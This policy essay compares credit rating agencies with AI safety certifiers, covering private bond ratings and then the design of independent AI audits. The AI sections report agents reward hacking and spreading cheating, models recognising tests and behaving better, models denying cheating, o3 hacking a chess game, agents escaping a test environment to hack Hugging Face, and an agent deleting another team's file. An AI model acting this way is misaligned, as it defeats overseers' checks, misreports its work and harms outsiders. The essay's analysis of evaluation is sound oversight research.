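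The economists counted a loss when an insurer wrote down a bond because it no longer expected full repayment. Agencies also downgraded privately rated bonds less often, even though insurers wrote them down more often. This is evidence against treating stable private ratings as a sign of quality. The economists estimated that lowering every private rating by two notches would require insurers to hold about $4 billion more capital.

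In a detailed reply published by KBRA, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) argue that a write-down is an accounting decision, not a default, and that the Columbia paper counts a tiny write-down the same as a huge one. They add that its data do not identify which agency rated each bond, so the results cannot show that any particular agency was lenient. They also object that the two-notch figure is an inference. The clearest evidence came from bonds below investment grade, which make up only about 10% of the privately rated total, but the capital estimate applies the adjustment to all privately rated bonds.

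The last objection is a good one, and so is the point about the size of write-downs. If privately rated bonds have twice as many losses but each loss is half as large, the expected loss is the same. The complaint about accounting is weaker because insurers apply the same rules to both kinds of bond. The comparison would mislead only if insurers wrote down privately rated bonds more readily, and Cox and colleagues do not show that they do.

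Cox and colleagues also argue that $4 billion hardly matters because it is only about 0.5% of the industry's capital. But the capital ratios they give imply that insurers must hold about $87 billion, so the same adjustment would raise the requirement by nearly 5%. The industry holds much more capital than required and could easily absorb the increase. This is reassuring about insurers' solvency, but it does not show whether the ratings are accurate.

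*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing bonds from the same company in the same quarter, so the company's condition cannot explain any difference in their capital charges. After allowing for features of the bonds, the researchers found that the charge on a privately rated bond was 1.9 percentage points lower than on a publicly rated one, more than twice the difference between the charges for AAA and A-. When a bond switched from a public to a private rating, its charge usually fell.

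They also found that insurers hit harder by the 2021 reform bought more privately rated bonds. The reform seemed to make those insurers' portfolios safer, but about half of the improvement disappeared once the economists corrected for inflated private ratings. Comparing bonds from the same company gives stronger evidence of inflated ratings than comparing different companies, although the bonds can still differ in ways that the data do not record, such as the quality of the collateral.

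At the same grade, privately rated bonds also paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest than publicly rated ones. Investors demand extra interest for holding bonds that are hard to sell, so hidden default risk may not explain the whole gap.

Drexler and Polacek tried to separate the two. They found a larger interest gap of 1.26 percentage points, about the difference between public bonds rated A- and BBB-, or three notches. They then compared default rates, counting a bond as defaulted if an insurer reported it in the lowest regulatory category. Privately rated bonds defaulted 0.5 percentage points more often than similar publicly rated ones, a difference they equate to one notch.

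Much of the rest seems to come from illiquidity. Selling an entire issue raised the yield on a privately rated bond by 0.47 percentage points more than on a publicly rated one, though part of that estimate was statistically weak. Secrecy may also cause some of the illiquidity, because a buyer who can't see a rating, or doesn't trust it, will want a discount.

The extra interest therefore overstates how inflated private ratings are on average. The simple default rates still look bad for the private ratings that matter most to insurers:

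| Initial grade | Private rating: defaults per year | Public rating: defaults per year |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 0.43% | 0.09% |
| Below investment grade | 0.80% | 0.87% |

Publicly rated bonds below investment grade defaulted nearly ten times as often as investment-grade ones. For privately rated bonds the ratio was less than two, so the grade was a much weaker guide to default risk. Among the safer half of bonds, Drexler and Polacek estimate that privately rated ones had a default risk 1.3 percentage points higher, equivalent to about three rating notches. The difference almost vanished when they compared bonds that paid similar interest. Investors seem to have recognised the extra risk and demanded higher interest for it, while the capital rules used the rating without adjusting for that risk.

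### How much good years can show

All three studies found that private ratings are too generous, but they differ on which bonds. The Columbia economists found the clearest evidence among bonds below investment grade, while Drexler and Polacek found extra defaults only in the safer half. Drexler and Polacek also found that large insurers exposed to the 2021 reform were already buying more privately rated bonds in 2018 and that the effect had disappeared by 2025, whereas Gschossmann and colleagues found that it began around 2021 and was still growing afterwards.

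Different methods could explain some of this, but so could the small number of defaults. Drexler and Polacek had only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds. Dividing these by grade, year and type of bond leaves so few in each group that a few defaulting companies could change the group's results.

Comparing different kinds of bonds over the same years is useful even before a downturn, because a strong economy alone cannot explain why one kind defaulted more often than another. Waiting for a recession before asking agencies to explain the difference would be unreasonable.

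The size of the gap is much less certain, because it could change in a recession. Suppose public bonds default 0.5% of the time on average and private bonds with the same grade default 1% of the time, but the private ones depend more on a shared risk. In the copula model used earlier, set ρ at 0.10 for the public bonds and 0.30 for the private ones:

| Economic conditions | Public bonds defaulting | Private bonds defaulting |
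|---|---|---|
| Somewhat better than usual (*M* = 0.5) | 0.20% | 0.09% |
| One-in-a-hundred bad year (*M* = −2.33) | 2.6% | 10.5% |

The private bonds are twice as risky on average, but they look twice as safe in the good year and default four times as often in the bad year. Real privately rated bonds have already done worse than public bonds in fairly good years. That gap could grow a great deal in a recession if they also have more risk in common than public bonds do, or shrink if they have less.

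Interest rates on the bonds reflect investors' guesses about a recession, so they might show this sooner than defaults will. But an investor who fears a recession also fears having to sell a bond when nobody wants to buy it. Drexler and Polacek used trades between insurers and other investors in recent years to estimate the cost of selling, and note that bonds that are easy to sell can quickly become hard to sell.

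## Certifying AI systems: where the comparison holds and where it fails

An AI certifier is an outside body that vouches for the safety of an AI system or its developer. Like a rating agency in 2005, it has to judge a new product that has had little chance to fail. Several papers have compared the two jobs, focusing mostly on who should oversee the certifier and who should pay it.

### What earlier comparisons concluded

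Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that AI companies should have to buy oversight from competing private regulators, while governments set the results those regulators must achieve. Both were affiliated with the AI developer OpenAI at the time. They cite the rating agencies as an example of how their proposal could fail, and blame the agencies' failure mainly on weak oversight by the SEC.

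Clark and Hadfield conclude that overseers need money and independence, that a few firms should not dominate the market, and that the threat to remove a bad certifier must be credible. The point about oversight fits the history of credit ratings well, but the point about competition fits badly, since corporate ratings became more generous as Fitch grew, and CDO raters relaxed their standards when a competitor was more lenient. Clark and Hadfield's answer is to have governments judge private regulators on outcomes, which could work for failures common enough to count. But a government that judged S&P this way in 2006 would have seen almost no defaults among the mortgage bonds S&P had rated AAA.

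Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine systems for auditing risky industries. Governments did more of the auditing themselves where outsiders could be badly hurt, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, with private firms doing more routine audits. By their rough count, the SEC had 30 people overseeing rating agencies, few of them technical specialists, while American regulators had 1,800 people auditing aircraft safety. They think AI would need hundreds of people.

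Their method describes how industries are audited but doesn't measure whether the audits work. It also scores securities ratings low on potential harm to outsiders, which is hard to accept after 2008. A government following the same logic in 2005 might well have left the rating agencies alone.

Other papers discuss the risk that payment will bias evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that philanthropy and the AI companies themselves fund most outside assessments, and warns that competition for company contracts could lead to "rubber stamping". *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) makes the comparison with issuer-pays ratings directly. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveys audits in other fields and finds clear precedents for auditors being compromised because the companies they audited chose or paid them. Evaluators paid by AI companies have much the same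 incentive as the rating agencies did, but none of this work shows that one has passed an AI system it should have failed.

### A mild record of a changing product

Most of what people know about AI failures comes from ordinary use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaviour by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. About 79% describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% describe severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They are also weak evidence of how the same systems would behave under attack or with more power. The rating agencies had the same difficulty when they used loans made while house prices were rising to predict losses if prices fell.

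An average can also hide a high error rate for one group. According to Raji and colleagues, the US government's regular tests of facial recognition went for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. The systems turned out to misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

A subprime loan stayed the same during the two years an analyst waited for its repayment record, but AI developers replace their models much faster. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to measure hacking ability. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both of these OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Experts took five months to build the network, according to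 Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. The institute had expected it to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Other tests also found a large jump between the two generations. The success rates on FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, two sets of hacking tasks, come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the refusal rates from OpenAI:

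| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs solved | None | 11 of 11 |
| FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Disallowed hacking requests refused | 59% | 91.5% |

As the last row illustrates, a more capable model is not always a more dangerous product. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and OpenAI had made those safeguards much stronger. But an attacker can rephrase a refused request. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. A certifier could not have told from the old model's test results whether the new product was safer or more dangerous overall.

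A certificate has to name the exact version of a model, because a model can change while keeping the same name. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Chance alone would produce an improvement that large about one time in five, but the newer version also solved a second simulation, which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

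Having a track record only from mild conditions is about as much of a problem for an AI certifier as it was for the rating agencies. The pace of change makes the certifier's job harder, and there is strong evidence of this, at least for hacking.

### Copies that fail together

Every copy of an AI model contains the same numbers and works in the same way, unlike mortgages, which belong to different borrowers. A certifier can therefore test the product itself by testing one copy. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also correct every copy at once, whereas a rating agency could do nothing to improve a bad mortgage. But a request that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. Once someone publishes a way around the safeguards, every copy is vulnerable until the developer fixes the flaw.

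The evidence suggests that checking one model's work with a model from another developer protects a company less than it might hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the gain in reliability that independence would have allowed. The same review cites evidence that errors become more alike as models become more capable, and that models used as judges favour models that resemble them, a bias that could distort the results of any certifier that uses AI to grade AI.

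*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. Under the effective sample size formula used earlier for bonds, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

I'm cautious about that figure because the method makes a high correlation likely. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw in their reasoning. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general objection that two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts,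 even if nothing else connects them.

The objection matters more for explaining shared errors than for deciding whether a second model is a good backup. Borrowers in Nevada and Florida did not cause each other's defaults either, but they defaulted together. If some situations are hard for every model, buying from several developers won't help much there. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that counting developers can overstate how diverse a group of models is.

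AI agents can also pass bad behaviour to each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

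A certifier that tested one agent at a time would have badly underestimated the cheating in these groups. Testing that way is like rating each RMBS tranche separately and then assuming that a hundred of them would behave independently. Shared failure makes the certifier's problem at least as hard as the rating agencies' was. The evidence for shared failure is good in programming and among agents working together, but nobody has measured how strongly rare, severe failures are correlated.

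### Tests that developers and models know about

AI developers can shape models to suit public tests, much as lenders could shape loans to suit the information that raters used. Before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta privately tried 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes simulations suggesting that trying 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points. On the leaderboard's scale, a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of votes, so the chosen variant would look better than an equally good model. Publishing only the best score inflates the result in the same way as rating shopping.

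Old tests can also overstate a model's ability, even without deliberate selection. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so familiarity with the older ones may not explain the whole gap.

The certifier can respond by keeping its tests secret and replacing them often. Secrecy helps an AI certifier more than it would have helped the rating agencies. Secret tests let the certifier observe behaviour the developer could not prepare for, whereas a secret rating model would still have depended on the lender's file. But tests are hard to replace often if each takes five months to build.

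Unlike a mortgage, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of test tasks and behaves well in all of those. The certifier will measure a rate of 1%, and running more of the same tests will only make it more confident in the wrong number. Anthropic has investigated such "evaluation awareness" on BrowseComp, a test of web research. *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026) lists that work among the background to a series of cheating cases.

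Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated when the UK institute tested them on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it. A model may also recognise its tests, which makes certifying it harder than rating a structured product. It is difficult to say how much harder, because testers don't see the behaviour that matters.

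### Putting the system under stress

The certifier's greatest advantage is that it can create bad conditions instead of waiting for them. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 cheated by hacking the game in 88% of its runs. The earlier o1-preview tried to do so in 36% of 123 runs. Thousands of winnable games might never have revealed this behavior. A developer can also repeat old attacks on each new model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, and then search for new ones.

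S&P couldn't lower house prices in 2005 to see what would happen to a bond, so it had to calculate the effect of a fall, and it greatly underestimated the loss. A tester can put an AI system in a difficult position and observe what it does, so a faulty model of its response can't cause the same mistake.

A stress test doesn't measure how likely the stress is. A certifier can't learn from Palisade's 88% how often people will give an AI system an important task that it cannot complete honestly. The certifier also has to think of the right stress to test, which may be harder than it was for the rating agencies. The agencies knew that house prices were the main danger to mortgages, while AI has no single danger that is so easy to name.

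Realistic tests can hurt people. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK institute. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a hacking test. Testers can isolate the system more strictly, but that makes the test less like real use and perhaps easier for the system to recognise as a test. They also can't test the effects of millions of agents working across an economy.

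Even with these limits, being able to stress a system deliberately makes the certifier's problem much easier than the rating agencies' was, and the evidence for single systems is strong. A tester can create hundreds of different situations in a week, while an agency with five years of data had five observations of the economy.

### Common failures show quickly, rare ones don't

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its own safety tests. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The test covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still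 using.

The tracker launched about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra was released, while even early payment defaults on mortgages could take a year to appear. Common failures are therefore much easier to find in AI systems than they were in mortgages.

People can still miss cheating if they don't look closely. Two earlier audits of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, then examined 1,518 runs by 22 models one by one and found that, under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The audits covered different models and counted different things, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. The average success rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when only honest solutions counted.

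Rare failures are a different matter. This table gives the chance that a certifier sees at least one failure, if every run is independent:

| True failure rate | 250 runs | 10,000 runs | 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.025% | 1% | 63% |

A million runs is feasible for short questions but not for long tasks. The cheapest reported attack on Zero Energy cost about $50 in computing, so a million runs at that price would cost $50 million. The runs would not be independent either. Repeating 25 scenarios thousands of times is a bit like adding more loans from the same year, because it measures those scenarios precisely but leaves others untested. A system that fails once in a million uses would still fail about ten times a day if people used it ten million times a day.

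Common failures may still help to predict rare ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about high-stakes settings. InternetUA also mentions an August 2026 study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This evidence is a good reason to trust a model that cheats in 60% of runs less than one that cheats in 1%, but it doesn't give the probability of a disaster for either.

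### No common unit and no market price

AI certifiers have no common unit like Moody's expected loss. Gray Swan gives GPT-6.2 Astra scores of 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, each of which is the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards. Its score of 0.8% for cheating is the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The sum of these scores would be meaningless, and a small rise in the chemical weapons score could matter far more than a large rise in the cheating score.

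Without a common unit, it is hard to say how safe is safe enough, or to prove later that a certificate was wrong. The agencies' experience suggests that separate scores have one small benefit, which is that they don't encourage the mistake investors made when they took AAA to mean the same thing on a CDO as on a company's bond. I still think the lack of a unit makes the certifier's problem harder.

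There also seems to be no market price that could signal danger in a particular AI model, as the ABX index did for mortgage bonds. A developer's share price mostly reflects expected profits, and might rise when a model becomes more capable of causing harm. Insurance premiums could eventually reflect the risk, but only for harms that insurers cover. This disadvantage follows from how these markets work, but there is little direct evidence on how much a price would help.

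### Harm to outsiders and losses nobody could repay

People who bought AAA bonds had their own money at stake, and some of them looked beyond the rating. An AI company's customers may be happy with a system that harms someone else. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The mortgage crisis also hurt many people who had never bought a bond, so the difference is one of degree, but fewer AI customers have a reason to question a certificate. The incidents of 2026 show that the problem is real, but not how common it will be.

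Penalties would also discipline a certifier less if the possible damage were much more than the certifier was worth. This was already true of the rating agencies. S&P and Moody's settled with federal and state authorities for about $2.2 billion, roughly 0.5% of the $420 billion of CDO write-downs.

Suppose a certifier is worth $100 million, and approving a doubtful system creates a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm to society is $1 billion, but the certifier's own expected loss is at most $100,000, because it can't lose more than it has. It would therefore expect to profit from approving the system for any extra fee above $100,000. Raising the fine from $100 million to $1 trillion would not change this. The same reasoning applies to any loss far larger than the certifier's assets, although how likely AI is to cause such a loss is disputed.

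Some lawyers wanted to hold rating agencies strictly liable for bad ratings, even if the agencies had been careful. Langenbucher (2026) argues in *AI Gatekeepers* that this proposal would not transfer well to AI certifiers. Langenbucher also notes that market participants often cannot tell afterwards whether a gatekeeper failed, so a careless certifier might escape even a penalty it could afford.

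## Designing a certifier of AI systems with these failures in view

Fines alone cannot make a certifier careful, so a lot depends on who chooses and pays it, what its certificates may claim, and who checks certificates already issued. Hardly anyone has compared such arrangements for AI, so most of the evidence comes by analogy from credit ratings and audits in other fields.

### Who chooses the certifier and who pays

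AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators today. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer opts in or commissions and pays for them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's, and tensions over publishing the findings soon followed. The arrangement is quick and lets evaluators test unreleased models, but it has the same conflict of interest as the issuer-pays model. There is direct evidence that this conflict distorted CDO ratings, but only an analogy to suggest that it distorts AI evaluations.

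American lawmakers mostly want to keep the developer as the certifier's customer and require the certifier to have a government license. Supporters argue that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Fathom, a nonprofit that drafted model legislation, wants licensed certifiers to compete and improve their methods, with the government removing those whose work proves inadequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that each certifier would build a track record it would want to protect.

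The history of credit ratings gives little support to the argument that competition and track records will keep certifiers reliable, because reputation is a weak check on errors that rarely become visible. Threatening to revoke a certifier's license is more promising, but only if the government can recognise bad work before a disaster.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI developers to hire a certifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The department could order a new assessment at any time to check an earlier one. Certifiers would send their reports to the department and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not suppress an unfavorable one.

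The bill would also protect licensed certifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Certifiers might refuse the work without some protection, and a victim could recover little from a small firm anyway. But the credit rating agencies also had legal protection, which gave them one less reason to be careful.

### Bills and pilots

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But as of September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after July 23, when the House referred the bill to two committees. None of the AI bills that did clear committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January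 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

California's SB 813 originally offered developers protection from lawsuits if they met a private certifier's standards. The bill seemed dead in July 2026, but Kalkar and colleagues list a weaker version as enacted in September. The state will designate qualified certifiers, but no developer has to use one.

Connecticut's consumer protection department will run a pilot with up to five certifiers, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Companies can choose whether to take part. Certification will help them in court but won't fully protect them. The pilot could provide some of the first direct evidence on licensed AI certifiers, if the state records refusals as well as approvals. It will be hard to tell whether certification makes companies safer, because careful companies may be more likely to volunteer.

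Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would override closely related state laws, including this one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers would have fewer conflicting rules, but researchers would lose a chance to compare regulatory systems.

### Assigning the certifier

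A board could choose the certifier, even if the developer still paid. Congress nearly did this for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board to assign an agency to each new structured product. Issuers could still have bought extra ratings, but they could not have chosen the agency that gave the first one.

The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the idea and to write a rule if it found one necessary or appropriate, wording that made it easy for the SEC to do nothing. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 without endorsing any system and recommended a public roundtable. The roundtable took place in May 2013, but no rule followed. Opponents had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved.

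Manns (2011), in *Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*, suggested to the SEC a way to keep some competition among rating agencies. An independent board would charge buyers of new debt a small percentage fee, and agencies would bid for each job on price and on the checks they promised to carry out. The board would set minimum checks so that no agency could win by skipping them to lower its price, and it would count an agency's past negligence against it in later bids. Manns accepted that the government or the financial industry might capture such a board, and proposed balancing its membership or appointing experts with no ties to the debt markets.

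The best direct test of assigning auditors comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully than auditors chosen and paid by the factories, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

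A board could check an AI certifier's tests for common failures by having someone else repeat them, but a judgment about one-in-a-million failures would be harder to check. Assigning certifiers at random also wouldn't correct mistakes they share. If a board had assigned S&P and Moody's to CDOs at random in 2006, both would still have used the Gaussian copula with correlations that were too low.

### Insurers as certifiers

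In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers should carry liability insurance, so that the insurer judging a system's safety pays when its judgment is wrong. An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much. It could hire the same specialists as any other certifier, and the government would mainly have to set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay.

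Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of consumer products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment could start fires. American car insurers similarly fund crash tests. Both are good models for common harms, because fires and crashes happen often enough for insurers to learn from the claims they receive.

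Weil acknowledges that premiums will not reflect the risk of catastrophes too large to insure, because an insurer, like any certifier, cannot lose more than it has. If an insurer has $10 billion and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, its premium only needs to cover 1% of the expected harm. Weil concedes that for harms this large, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, make developers share the cost of one another's catastrophes, and keep public oversight of extreme risks. Weil also argues that many precautions against insurable harms, such as stronger containment during tests, would reduce extreme risks too. This is plausible for a breakout like the one at OpenAI, but nobody has measured to what extent it is true.

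The mortgage crisis also offers fairly direct evidence that having money at stake does not ensure accurate judgment. AIG guaranteed CDO tranches with its own capital and still misjudged them badly. Insurance removes much of the motive to please a client, but an insurer can still sincerely underestimate a rare event, and it will look profitable until that event happens.

A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute does not need developers' fees, and it can examine risks too large for any insurer to cover. But it has to recruit specialists whom AI companies pay very well, and political pressure may replace commercial pressure. We cannot test this option against the ratings record, because no government agency graded subprime bonds alongside the private rating agencies.

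The ratings evidence supports not letting developers choose their own certifiers, but it does not show which arrangement would be best instead. An assigned certifier seems best for routine tests, since the Gujarat experiment tried something close to it. For catastrophic risks, the case for a public body rests mostly on the weaknesses of the alternatives.

### Keeping a certifier independent

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes safeguards for cases where developers pay their auditors. Auditors would disclose all their financial ties to developers and use standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting their new jobs. The waiting period could make it harder to hire experts, and the history of credit ratings provides little evidence on whether it would help.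 *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body to audit the auditors.

A 2025 standard called AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators need enough access to the model, computing power and time, and control over their methods and how they present the results. These conditions protect an evaluation from interference, but an evaluator could meet all of them and still get most of its income from one company.

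Limiting the share of a certifier's income that can come from one client would make it less dependent on any single developer. The history of ratings supports such a limit, since agencies were slowest to downgrade their most profitable clients. But the market for certifying the most advanced AI may be too small for it. A certifier with four clients that pay equally gets 25% of its income from each, about the share of Moody's CDO business, by value, that came from Merrill Lynch. A 10% limit would require at least ten clients. With fewer, the certifier would need other kinds of work, or the developers would have to pay into a common fund.

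Evaluators can also depend on a developer for things other than fees. In a study of 12 African AI evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access they needed were at most partly independent. That result follows partly from how the study defines independence, but a developer that provides free computing time can still take it away after a bad report.

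*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so that none gets too close to a company. Each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems from scratch, and a fast-moving developer may not allow time for that. Rotation would help less if developers chose the replacements.

### What a certificate can claim

Suppose a certifier runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

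*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is about 0.1% per trial. A system that people use a million times a day could therefore fail 1,000 times a day without contradicting the result. To lower the bound to one in a million, the certifier would need about three million clean trials.

The bound is much weaker if the trials are not independent. Suppose the certifier repeats a smaller number of situations, and the system always behaves the same way in a given situation. The repeats then add nothing, and only the number of different situations counts:

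| Different situations | Runs of each | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 25 | 120 | 11.3% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 95% |

Every row in the table describes 3,000 runs without a failure. Real systems vary somewhat between runs, so the true bound for repeated tests usually lies between the row's figure and 0.1%. A certifier should report both the number of situations and the number of runs, because the number of runs alone can be as misleading as a count of rated bonds that all depend on house prices.

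These bounds also assume that the trials are a random sample of real use. If 5% of real use is unlike anything in the test, the system could fail in all of those cases, and the overall bound rises to about 5.1%. If the system recognises 80% of the trials as tests and behaves well in all of them, only the other 600 of the 3,000 trials are informative, and the bound rises to 0.5%. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that assessors still struggle to build tests that measure what they are meant to measure and to predict how people will use AI.

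Retries can also let a system pass by chance. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. If its developer can keep making ineffective fixes and retesting, the system has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. The certificate should therefore list every attempt.

Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to name the version tested, the permitted uses and anything the evaluator did not examine. Buyers would prefer the convenience of a single grade, but the AAA ratings of structured products show how such a grade can mislead.

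The FRONTIER Act would have certifiers make a much broader judgment about whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This requires some estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, which no feasible number of clean trials can supply. Certifiers could still judge whether the precautions are sensible, but they should not present that judgment as a measured probability.

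### Declining to certify

Sometimes nobody can tell yet whether a system is safe. A certifier should be able to say so without calling the system dangerous, just as a rating agency can decline to rate a new product. It could also certify the system only for limited uses, much as some agencies cap ratings on data centre bonds.

Moody's became less willing to decline to rate products as competition grew, so the rules should ensure that certifiers don't lose money by refusing to certify a system. The FRONTIER Act would bar auditors' pay from depending on the result when they check whether developers follow their own safety rules. The same rule should apply to certifiers, who should receive their full fee even if they reach no conclusion. They should also publish their refusals so that a developer can't quietly try another firm.

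Making refusal easier will delay some safe and useful systems. A certifier could also start refusing out of habit, because critics will blame it for approving a system that causes a disaster but seldom for delaying a good one. After Dodd-Frank, the rating agencies seem to have protected themselves in a similar way by giving lower corporate ratings that were no more accurate. The evidence for making refusal easier comes from analogy, and nobody knows how many refusals would be too many.

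### Expiry and re-testing

A certificate should expire after a fixed period, and sooner if the system changes. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system which passed last month may behave differently today. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report at least every six months, and a warning within seven days if the certifier decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes listing the assumptions behind each finding and having the finding lapse automatically when an important one fails.

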